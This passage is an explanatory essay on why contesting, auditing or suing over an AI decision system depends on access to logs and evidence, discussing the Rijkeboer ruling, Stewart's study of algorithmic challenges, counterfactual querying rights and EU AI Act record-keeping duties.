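# Information rights in AI oversight: why contesting, auditing or suing over an AI system depends on learning what it did

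## What is a gateway right, and what depends on it?

Lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies use AI systems to score people, rank applications and select cases for investigation. When such a system wrongs someone, they can in principle contest the decision, call for an audit or sue. To do any of these, they or someone acting for them usually need to know what the system did, and the organisations that built and ran it hold most of that knowledge. Information rights are legal entitlements that let outsiders obtain this information. For example, data-protection law lets people demand their own files, and a court can compel a defendant to produce evidence.

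A *gateway right* is a right to information that a person must exercise before she can exercise other rights, such as the right to correction or compensation. The idea developed in European data-protection law around the right to see one's own file, in disputes that did not involve AI. How well it applies to an AI system depends on what a wronged person has to find out, and in what order.

### One refusal, step by step

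In an invented case, Mara applies to rent a flat. The letting agency runs her application through a scoring system licensed from a software company, the system returns 41 out of 100, and the agency sends her a form letter of refusal. Her score is low because the system has attributed to her the eviction of another woman with the same name. In the terms used in AI regulation, the software company is the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the agency is the *deployer*, which uses it. The setting is plausible, since *Data Access and AI Explainability* (Pasquale, 2025) names house-letting, along with banking and hiring, as a field where an algorithmic rating of someone's reliability can decide the outcome.

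Mara has an excellent case but doesn't know it, because the letter does not mention a score. She first has to learn that the agency used a system at all. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on that human-rights organisation's AI treaty, notes that people whose rights an AI system harms "may not become aware of such impacts". EU law partly addresses this problem. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, as giving people a right to know that an organisation is using automated decision-making or profiling on them.

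Next, somebody has to have kept a record of the data the system used. Pasquale imagines a lender that "cleans" an applicant's data before scoring her. The lender discards fifty visits to a newspaper's website in one day because it assumes her browser had a glitch. A copy of the data as originally collected would not match what went into the model. Mara likewise needs the entry as the system received it, including the wrong eviction.

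She then needs a right to see that record. Parents in the Netherlands did not have one when the tax authority used a learning algorithm in assessing childcare benefits and wrongly accused many families. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Mara would usually make an *access request*, a demand under data-protection law to see the data an organisation holds about her and how it uses them. Those data should include the score itself. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, argues in its submission *ICO consultation on Right of Access Guidance* that the right covers opinions and inferences about a person as well as the facts she supplied.

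Suppose the agency now sends Mara the number 41 and a line about "rental reliability". That gives her some explanation, but she can't do much with it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who is told that her risk score was 0.73. She may understand the decision and still have no way to check the score or find out what would have changed it. She lacks *access to evidence*, meaning the ability to see or test enough of a system's inputs, outputs or logic to check a decision. Stewart proposes letting people resubmit their case with altered inputs to see whether the outcome changes, which would not require the company to reveal the model's internals. Mara could remove the eviction and see her score change from 41 to, say, 78.

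After that, she needs a body that will hear her case and has the power to order a correction, and she needs the agency and the software company to carry it out. Stewart lists the ways this can still fail. A person may have evidence but no forum, a forum may have no standards for deciding who wins, or a victory may change nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the file.

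Stewart presents these failures as a pipeline in which each stage requires the one before it. The first stage is opacity, where the person does not know why the organisation decided as it did, and the next is explanation without evidence. An important difference from Mara's story is that the pipeline has no separate stage for cases where nobody made a record.

### What contestation, audit and liability require

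A *remedy* is anything that puts a wrong right, such as a reversed decision, a correction, an order to change a system, or money. Mara's case is one of *contestation*, which means challenging a particular decision before the organisation that made it, a regulator or a court. For that she needs facts about her own case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that someone in her position should get the values the system used for her, a limited number of test queries and a chance to supply further information, and should be told whether other, equally good models would have reached a different answer. The paper concedes that all this could expose company secrets and cost a lot to administer, but argues that without such information the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision risks becoming meaningless. That seems right for a case like Mara's,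 though it leaves open how many test queries are enough.

An *audit* is a structured examination of a system by someone other than the team that built it. Mara's file is nearly useless to an auditor. To check whether the system marks down applicants with foreign surnames, the auditor needs scores for thousands of people and some account of what the provider designed the system to do and how it tested it. An audit could also find the system accurate on average even though Mara's 41 was wrong.

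*Liability* is legal responsibility to compensate for harm. If Mara spends three months in a hostel because of the refusal, she has a loss, but a court will generally also want to know what caused it and who is responsible. The provider may have matched court records on names alone, or it may have warned its customers to check birth dates and the agency did not check them. The Council of Europe ties accountability to the ability to trace actions and decisions back to particular people or organisations, and calls accountability inseparable from transparency.

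These remedies depend on four main kinds of information. A *log* is an automatic record, made at the time, of what a system received, did and produced. The deployer or the provider holds it. Regulators and courts may ask for it, and the person concerned may ask for her part of it. *Model documentation* describes a model's purpose, tests, limits and risks. The provider writes it and often publishes a version called a *model card*, and auditors and regulators may ask for what the public version leaves out. An *incident report* is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The provider or deployer usually files it, and outsiders depend largely on what the company or the authority chooses to publish. *Training-data provenance* is the record of what data a model was trained on, where it came from and on what legal terms. The provider holds it, and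 those who ask for it include regulators, copyright owners and, through *discovery* (the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence), people who sue.

### The case of the erased disclosures

The leading judgment on why access comes before other rights concerns a Dutch municipal register. M.E.E. Rijkeboer had moved to another municipality and wanted to know who had received his former address from the city of Rotterdam. In October 2005 he asked for every disclosure of his data over the previous two years. The city told him only about disclosures from the most recent year. Dutch law required it to keep those details for just one year, and an automated system had erased the older entries. His name, address and other basic data could stay on file for much longer.

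Rijkeboer complained to the city and lost, then sued and won in the Rotterdam district court. The city appealed, and the Dutch Council of State asked the EU's highest court whether the one-year limit was compatible with Directive 95/46, the data-protection law that preceded the GDPR. Rotterdam and the Dutch, Czech, Spanish and British governments argued that the right of access covers only information an authority still holds, and that the directive allowed access to end once the authority had lawfully erased the information.

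The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, thought this overlooked a problem with deletion. Destroying data normally protects people, but it also destroys the traces of how someone used the data. A person can therefore look protected but never learn what happened to his information, since he can't request records that no longer exist.

In *Rotterdam v Rijkeboer* (2009), the European Court of Justice reasoned that privacy includes being able to be certain that one's data are accurate and go only to authorised recipients. Nobody can check that without seeing the data and the list of recipients. Access is therefore "necessary" for the rights to have data corrected, erased or blocked, to have earlier recipients told of the change, to object to processing, and to sue for damage. A person can hardly seek damages for a disclosure he cannot discover, so the right of access "must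 of necessity relate to the past". Any time limit on the records has to leave people able to use the rights that depend on access. The Court held that keeping the disclosure records for one year, while keeping the basic data for much longer, did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would place an excessive burden on the authority.

This ruling strongly supports the gateway idea but still allows deletion. The Court left each country to decide how long the information must be kept, considering factors such as the time limits for lawsuits, the sensitivity of the data and the number of recipients. It left the final assessment of the Dutch rule to the Dutch courts. Some governments had argued that people don't need a right to ask about past recipients because they already get a notice about recipients when an organisation collects their data. The Court rejected this argument because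 giving notice and answering later requests are separate duties, and the notice does not reduce the right to ask.

The law firm Timelex concluded that an organisation subject to access requests has a duty to keep log files, since otherwise it could not produce the list of recipients. A right of access can therefore carry a duty to keep records. But if the older entries were already gone, as the Dutch court's account of the facts indicates, no ruling could tell Rijkeboer who had received his address in the first of the two years he asked about.

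### Who uses the word

Lawyers introduced the word "gateway" after the Court applied reasoning like that in *Rijkeboer* to the GDPR in a 2023 case about a credit-information agency. The CJEU's *GDPR* (2023), the Court's press release on that case, explains that a person can obtain copies of whole documents or database extracts if that is "essential" for using her other rights effectively. Bird & Bird's *New CJEU Judgment on Access Requests by Data Subjects*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, calls access a "gateway right" for exercising other rights.

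Other writers make the same claim with varying strength. Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, calls access a *conditio sine qua non*, meaning that the other data rights cannot be enforced without it, and therefore worries about companies that invoke trade secrets to refuse it. Custers and Heijne call access "essential" and give the example that nobody can judge whether data are correct without being able to view them. In its short guide *Right of access* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, says only that access makes it "easier" to use rights such as erasure and correction.

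The restrained wording is probably more accurate. Mara needs the information, and a right is only one way to get it. If a clerk happened to mention the eviction, she could demand a correction without making an access request. She would also hardly need to see her file to demand that the agency erase everything it holds on her. But she can't count on a clerk telling her, and for most people in her position a legal right is the only dependable source. That is a good enough reason to keep the word "gateway", provided nobody takes it to mean that people can never demand correction or erasure without first using that right.

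The same pattern appears outside data protection. The OECD describes access to government information as a fundamental right because it enables people to learn of their other rights and exercise them. McDonagh (2013), in *The Right to Information in International Human Rights Law*, examines this "instrumental approach", in which a right to information is recognised because it serves other rights. The risk of this justification is that a court that sees no other right at stake may see no reason to order disclosure. That risk is smaller in data protection, because the EDPB confirms that individuals need not give any reason for their requests.

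None of these sources describes access as sufficient. Busuioc and colleagues call transparency an "indispensable first step" but insist that parliaments, courts or other forums must take up the information, question it and be able to impose consequences.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A simple model helps to separate two claims that are easy to run together: that later remedies depend on information, and that information should therefore come first. Suppose *n* stages lie between a wronged person and a remedy. Let *p*₁ be the share of wronged people who pass the first stage, *p*₂ the share of those remaining who pass the second, and so on. The share who end up with a remedy is then

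R = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ

The table follows 1,000 people wronged in the way Mara was. **All the shares are invented.** The last column shows how many more people would get a remedy if that stage's share rose by 0.10 and the others stayed the same.

| Stage | Share who pass | People remaining | Extra remedies from a rise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the agency used a system | 0.50 | 500 | 7.2 |
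| A record exists and survives | 0.80 | 400 | 4.5 |
| Has a right to see it | 0.60 | 240 | 6.0 |
| Can understand or test it | 0.40 | 96 | 9.0 |
| Finds a body that will hear her | 0.50 | 48 | 7.2 |
| Obtains an order that corrects the result | 0.75 | 36 | 4.8 |

On these numbers R is 0.036, or 36 people in 1,000, although no single stage stops more than 60% of those who reach it. If the tribunal at the end of the chain heard everyone who reached it and always ordered the right correction, R would rise only to 0.096. The other 904 people would still drop out before the tribunal, so improving it would not help them. To this extent, the claim that everything depends on information is true.

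The same small improvement adds the most remedies at the weakest stage, which need not be the earliest. Because R is a product, the order of the stages doesn't affect it. If *p*ₖ rises by a small amount *d*, R rises by *d* × R/*p*ₖ, which is largest where *p*ₖ is smallest. In the table the weakest stage is the fourth, understanding and testing, and improving it yields twice as many extra remedies as the same improvement in record-keeping. With different invented numbers, the weakest stage could be the tribunal. A reformer who knew the real shares would also want to know what each improvement costs.

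The model includes only one route to a remedy, but a regulator might correct a whole batch of decisions without any of the applicants acting. It also treats the shares as independent. In practice, a tribunal with power to demand logs would increase the number of people who see them, and a company that expects no tribunal has less reason to keep logs. So a later stage can sometimes indirectly fix problems in an earlier one.

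### Why the record still has a claim to come first

The better argument for starting with records is that a tribunal set up later can still use them. The formula misses this because it leaves out time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the scoring system wrongs 1,000 applicants a year. In one country, agencies keep proper logs from the start, but there is no tribunal until the fourth year. Another country has a tribunal from the start, but its agencies begin logging only in the fourth year. For the first three years, nobody in either country can succeed with a claim. After that, the 3,000 people already wronged in the first country can take their cases to the new tribunal, if the time limits for claims allow it. The 3,000 in the second country still can't show their tribunal what the system did.

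Making and keeping a record of what an AI system did takes priority over other oversight measures, because no later law can create a record that nobody made at the time. A legislature can later create a forum, grant a right of access, or require agencies to write to everyone they scored. Even testing can wait if the provider has saved the version of the model that produced the score. This argument rests on the nature of records rather than on a count of remedies that failed because a record was missing. It also doesn't extend to all information rights, since the right to see the record, which is the gateway right proper, can come later.

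The loss isn't always total. Mara may have a copy of her application, and the other woman's eviction is presumably still in the court's archive, so a patient lawyer could piece together part of what happened. Logs also cost money to store, and they contain information about people, which is why the Advocate General in *Rijkeboer* began by granting that deletion ordinarily protects them. The argument supports keeping the records a later claim would need, for about as long as someone could still bring one.

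## Do challenges to automated decisions fail without access to evidence?

A saved record does little for a wronged person who never gets to see it. To test whether people without access to evidence actually lose, Stewart studied 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 in 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11.

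Whether those figures come close to answering the question depends largely on what Stewart counted as access and on the reasons for the ten losses without it.

### How Stewart counted

Stewart searched two legal databases for terms such as "algorithm" and "risk assessment" and reviewed about 800 results. More cases came from US regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' case trackers. Stewart included a case if an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against identifiable people, someone had formally challenged the decision, and the outcome was known or the history was full enough to classify.

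Stewart then graded how much the challengers could see. With full access, they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue what different inputs would have produced. With partial access, they saw outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate figures, but had no inputs or logic. With no access, the system remained opaque to them throughout. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or injunction for the challengers, or a regulator's formal finding against the organisation.

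| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Surprisingly, people who saw more of a system won less often than people who saw part of it. Stewart traces the difference to six suits against online platforms, which account for every failure in the top row. This leads to the study's main idea, that a challenger has to pass two gates. She must get the evidence (the *procedural gate*) and have a claim that the law recognises (the *doctrinal gate*). Stewart attributes the six failures to Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, for example, the plaintiffs argued that recommendation algorithms had amplified harmful content.

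Stewart grades all six suits as full access, which is hard to reconcile with how they ended. Courts dismissed them on the complaints alone, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and the company has not yet had to hand over internal documents. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court rejected the claim under the Anti-Terrorism Act and never reached Section 230. Legal doctrine did block these plaintiffs, but it did so before anyone had tested whether court procedure would let them obtain evidence. A new right to information would not have helped them unless the law on liability had changed too.

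### How far to trust the figures

Stewart did all the grading alone and knew how the cases had ended. After two weeks, Stewart regraded 50 cases and gave 47 of them the same grade for access. This shows that the grading was consistent, but not that another reader would agree with it.

The rule for borderline cases is a bigger problem. Stewart graded challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim, such as "the system penalizes applicants over 50", and as having no access if they could say only that the system was biased. Two rejected applicants who have never seen any documents could get different grades because one has a better-drafted complaint. Courts tend to dismiss vague complaints anyway, so the rule will make access look linked to success even if evidence made no difference. Of the 101 successes with access, 56 are in the partial group, and the paper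 does not report how many of those were borderline.

Selection can also make access to evidence appear to help a great deal when it has no effect. Suppose 200 people sue, half with strong claims and half with weak ones. Strong claims succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 10%, whether or not anyone sees the evidence. Judges find the strong claims more persuasive from the start, so they grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones. The people with access then win 82 of their 100 cases, and those without it win 18 of theirs.

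Stewart acknowledges this and adds that people may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing, which inflates the success rate among those who continue. Some selection works the other way, because lawyers turn down clients whose claims they can't prove, and those people aren't counted among the failures. The study therefore calls its results diagnostic, not causal.

The paper's counts are inconsistent, though none of the inconsistencies reverses the pattern. Adding up the case list in the appendix gives 94 successes out of 101 with access to evidence and 1 out of 14 without. Part of the discrepancy comes from disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which the main text describes as cases where people had evidence and lost anyway, but the appendix lists as having no access. Counting them as cases with access gives 94 of 104 and 1 of 11. The paper also reports that well-resourced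 challengers such as government agencies had access in every finished case, but gives the number of those cases as 85 in one place and 34 in another.

The list also gives short reasons for the failures, and not all of them clearly stem from a lack of evidence. Of the 13 failures marked as having no access to evidence, three were employment disputes with Uber and Lyft that ended because of arbitration agreements, and two were complaints on which the US Federal Trade Commission took no action. These people lacked a forum, and it is far from clear that evidence would have got them one. Some of the successes are doubtful too. One is a penalty against Bank of America for charging duplicate fees and withholding card rewards, which is weak evidence of what happens when a person contests an algorithm's decision.

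The 9% success rate in the bottom row is unstable because it is based on only 11 finished cases, so a few corrections could change it noticeably. Another 17 cases without access are still open, and the rate would rise to 64% if challengers won them all, though that is very unlikely.

In the publicly documented disputes, people who succeeded had nearly always seen something of how the system behaved. This is plausible because challengers usually have to prove their case, but the study doesn't show how many of the losers would have won with evidence. It suggests that challengers often need less than the source code, since people with partial access did very well. For example, patterns in the outputs of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, were enough for a US regulator to win an age-discrimination settlement.

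### A prisoner, some teachers and a state benefits office

The best-known loss in the no-access group is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and imposed sentences that began with six years in prison.

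Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court was sentencing him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this because he had seen the scores and 21 questions and answers about his history, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests, and could have challenged any wrong answer. He could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers, but neither could the judge. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the scores did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

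By Stewart's own definitions, Loomis had at least partial access, so his loss belongs in the other group. The phrase "a significant problem", which Stewart presents as the court's acknowledgment of the tool's opacity, comes from a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson and describes the judges' own failure to understand COMPAS. She thought they had made this worse by refusing a brief from Northpointe.

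Seeing the COMPAS formula probably would not have shortened Loomis's sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He had reason to defend his own decision, but if that was true, full access would have given Loomis a better argument without changing his prison term.

A federal court in Texas reached a different result the next year. The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS that compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. Education Week (2017) reports that the district could dismiss teachers over these ratings. The district's stated goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The program divided a teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and placed anyone below −2 in the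 lowest band. Teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 therefore got different ratings for nearly identical results.

SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Checking her own data would not have been enough for a teacher, because each score depended on everyone else's. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change all the others.

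The judge relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court held that their hearings were unfair because the laboratory's samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The court did not accept a description of the laboratory's general methods as a substitute.

The Houston judge allowed only the teachers' claim about unverifiable scores to proceed and dismissed the others, including the argument that EVAAS was irrational. The district then settled, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no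 contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

This case is missing from Stewart's list and would not fit easily there. The teachers got the policy changed without being able to verify a score, because the court treated their inability to verify it as a wrong in itself. The judge wrote that the district could not keep a policy that depended on SAS's secrets, although SAS could keep those secrets. Few people can use this route. The teachers had a constitutional claim because their employer was a public body and the law protected their interest in their jobs. Someone rejected for a job by a private company can't make the same argument.

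Stewart records only one success without access to evidence, and it came outside the courts. In 2021 California's unemployment-benefits agency locked out large numbers of people to try to stop fraud. By Stewart's account, public outcry and pressure from legislators got the lockouts reversed and the system abandoned, without anyone having to show why it had flagged a particular person.

Stewart takes the episode to show what people must resort to when they can't contest decisions individually. Political pressure worked because the lockouts hit many people at once, and a single refused tenant like Mara has no such leverage. However, the study drew its cases mainly from legal and enforcement records, which would miss most reversals of this kind, so one example in its list is little evidence of how often they happen.

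### Is an explanation enough?

Houston explained its system to teachers by giving them an overview of the model, a description of its methods and a guide to reading their reports. The court held that this fell short because none of it let them check a score. European law has put more weight on explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what an explanation of a credit score must contain.

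Stewart found that challengers with access to evidence succeeded at about the same rate whatever explanation the organisation had given: 94% with a detailed explanation, 92% with a general one and 94% with none. All four challengers who had received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence failed.

The study doesn't show that explanations are useless. Almost everyone won, so a better explanation could hardly have raised the success rate, and the comparison group without access had only a handful of cases. The study also covers only legal disputes, so it leaves out anyone who used a good explanation to get a mistake fixed over the phone.

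A better argument starts from three uses of evidence that Stewart identifies. A person can *verify* that the organisation had the right data and processed it correctly, *compare* her treatment with that of similar people, and *test* whether changing the inputs changes the result. Loomis could verify his answers to the questionnaire but not the calculation, and he could not compare or test anything. An explanation can tell someone where to look for a mistake, but she usually still has to trust the organisation about whether there is one.

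### A right to query the system

Stewart sets out rules for *counterfactual interrogation*, in which people resubmit their case with altered inputs. Anyone who received an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case and see the score, its margin of uncertainty and their ranking for each. The test would have to use the model version that made the decision. If the organisation had not kept that version, an adjudicator would presume in the person's favour.

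Some companies already tell rejected applicants that they would have succeeded with, say, a higher income, but the company chooses which example to give. Stewart's proposal would let the applicant choose which factors to change, so she could test the ones she suspects affected the decision. She also wouldn't need to file a lawsuit first, as she would to get discovery.

In the paper's worked example, an automated hiring screen gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time.

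| Change to the application | New score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

Maria would have grounds for appeal if a change turned her rejection into a pass. She would also have grounds if her ranking shifted by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the pass mark, or if at least three results fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Maria would win if it could only reply that it had trained the model on old data and didn't know why the score moved.

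The graduation year is her best evidence, because it reveals her age and should have little to do with whether she can do the job. Even that test is imperfect, because the altered application describes someone who graduated in 2011 and already has 25 years of experience, and a model may respond strangely to an impossible career. The last test is much weaker, because an employer may have good reason to prefer Spring Boot and REST to the older J2EE and SOAP. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to make no difference, and would have regulators draw up standard tests and adjudicators settle the remaining disputes.

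*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives another reason to be careful with results like Maria's. Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose chance of repaying is above a threshold *τ*. It should approve a person with characteristics *x* when *p*(*x*), her true chance of repaying, is above *τ*. But the lender has only a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data on file, *x̃*, so it approves her when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*. The decision can therefore be wrong because the model is inaccurate or because the data are.

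Suppose the model accepts one applicant and rejects another who is so similar that both should get the same answer. One of those decisions must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance. The paper proves that explanations that show a person the nearest case with a different outcome show only that the model errs somewhere near her case, even if her intuitions are correct. It reaches similar results for two other standard techniques: LIME, which estimates how each characteristic pushes the score up or down, and Anchors, which finds a set of characteristics that is enough to determine the decision.

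Maria chose her own comparison, but the same logic applies. If the graduation year shouldn't matter, then the scores of 0.42 and 0.71 can't both be right, and her test doesn't show which is wrong. That may not matter for an age discrimination complaint, which is about whether her age affected the score at all. To show that she deserved to pass, she needs more evidence. Stewart therefore seems right to treat such results as grounds for appeal rather than as automatic reversals.

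The paper describes three kinds of evidence that can go further. The simplest is an error in the person's data, such as Mara's misattributed eviction, together with a query showing that correcting it would change the outcome. The letting agency could hardly object that the new score was unreliable, since it had relied on the same model to reject her.

A person might also show that equally good models disagree about her. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices would have produced a different model of similar quality. Suppose they train 100 such models, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so there was at least a 30% chance that the one the company used would be wrong. The paper considers this a reason to contest the decision, but it doesn't specify how high the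 chance must be before the company should concede.

Finally, a person may have facts that the model didn't use. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she could produce her drafts and the document's version history. She can contest the result without learning much about the system, as long as someone will review her evidence.

### Gaming, secrecy, cost and rigged tests

An applicant who can query a system may learn how to fool it. Stewart's limit of 50 queries makes it impossible to map a complicated model, but an applicant could still find the cutoff for a single item by repeatedly halving the range. This takes about log₂ *N* queries for *N* possible values, or about ten for 1,000 income levels, so 50 queries would locate five cutoffs if the other items stayed fixed. The lender would still have to check payslips, which it should already be doing. People could also pool their queries.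 Stewart rates this risk as medium to high and would counter it by looking for coordinated patterns. For fraud detection and national security, the proposal allows access only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

Stewart's precedent is fair-housing testing in the United States, where matched pairs of testers apply for the same home to see whether, for example, race affects the answer. This testing has been used since 1968 without the gaming that critics might have predicted. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the testers are trained, come from civil-rights organisations and aren't looking for a home themselves, so they have little reason to game the process.

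Even an honest applicant who tries enough changes will find one that seems to matter by chance. Stewart estimates from informal testing that results for equivalent inputs can differ by 2 to 5 percentile points, and sets the main threshold at 15 to stay above that noise. But if an irrelevant change had a 5% chance of crossing a threshold by accident, someone who tried 50 unrelated changes would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring applicants to repeat a striking result with similar changes would help.

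Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to refuse to hand over code than to refuse to answer queries, because the queries would give Maria only scores and rankings. The limit on queries reduces any remaining risk but also makes the test less thorough.

Stewart reasons about cost from existing schemes. Handling a dispute over a US credit report costs $5 to $10, answering a GDPR request costs €15 to €50, and roughly 4% of American credit users file a dispute each year. The paper estimates that test systems would cost a single-digit percentage of deployment, but the estimate isn't based on a working system. Answering a letter is much cheaper than keeping every retired version of a model usable, and training a hundred alternative models for each lending product would cost even more. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that if an organisation can't support challenges to its automated decisions,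 perhaps it shouldn't automate them. That argument is persuasive for decisions about jobs and housing, but less so for a disputed discount.

An operator could also cheat by making the test system, which it runs, ignore names and graduation years while the live system went on using them. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and proposes surprise tests by regulators, penalties for treating test queries differently, and compulsory logs showing whether the two systems processed cases in the same way. Maria couldn't detect the cheating herself. If she resubmitted her original application and got 0.42 again, the test system might just have returned the stored score. To find out, someone would have to compare the logs of the original decision and the test, and would need a reason to trust that the operator had altered neither.

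## What must be recorded before anyone can find out what a system did?

Comparing two logs can expose a rigged test only if both are detailed enough. For a single decision like Mara's, the logs need little detail. The table lists what the letting agency and the software company would have to record between them, with invented entries, and what nobody could work out later without each item.

| Item | Mara's entry | What nobody can establish without it |
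|---|---|---|
| Input | The application as the model received it, with the eviction | Whether the score rested on a false fact |
| Model version | 3.1 | Which model to test |
| Settings | Missing income counts as zero | Whether the agency's choices caused the error |
| Output | 41 out of 100 | Whether the agency acted on the real result |
| Threshold | 45 | Why 41 led to a refusal, and how close she came |
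| Human action | A clerk approved the refusal after four seconds | Whether a person really checked the decision |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | Which data, version and rules applied that day |

The items depend on one another. Suppose the agency reruns Mara's application in June and gets 52. If the log records version 3.1 and the software company has saved that version, an expert can run it on the March data and see whether it gives 41 again. Without the version number, it is hard to tell why the scores differ. The company may have updated the model, somebody may have corrected the eviction record, or the agency may have changed how it treats missing income. Mara would have a different complaint in each case, and not always against the same organisation.

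A model's output must be stored because rerunning the model may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same question even with its randomness setting at zero. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged because the calculation varied slightly with how busy the server was.

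Existing logs are most likely to lack detail about the human action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The entry "approved" looks the same whether the clerk read Mara's file or clicked through 200 refusals in a morning without reading them.

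### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most high-risk systems that affect individuals are listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The annex does not mention renting out flats, so the logging requirement would help Mara only if her rental score counts as an assessment of creditworthiness.

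Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the current wording. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be built so that events can be recorded automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the resulting logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs under their existing record-keeping rules.

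Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes concern how the system behaves overall, and a provider could plausibly meet them without storing the threshold used to decide one applicant's case. The article has no general list of what to record, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

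The only minimum list of what a log must contain covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone whom the police stop because of a false match would also want the model version and the similarity score at which the system declares a match, but even this list omits both.

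The duty on providers and deployers to keep logs also applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Suppose Mara's agency sees only a score on a web page, the software company runs the model, and a data broker matched her name to the eviction. The agency can store its clerk's decision and the company can store the score, but the broker may hold the only record of the faulty match. The agency and the company could both comply fully, and Mara would still not learn where the eviction came from.

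Six months is short for someone who doesn't yet know that a system scored her. If the agency refused Mara on 3 March and deleted the log on 3 September, finding out in October would be too late to get it. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, which Mahale describes as twenty times as long. That comparison slightly overstates the difference, since the ten years run from the day the system went on the market, and a system may still be making decisions in its ninth year. Still, the general description of the system will usually be kept longer than the record of any particular decision. The six months are a minimum, and people can use the reasoning in *Rijkeboer* to argue for a longer period where their other rights depend on the record.

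### The gap between explanation and records

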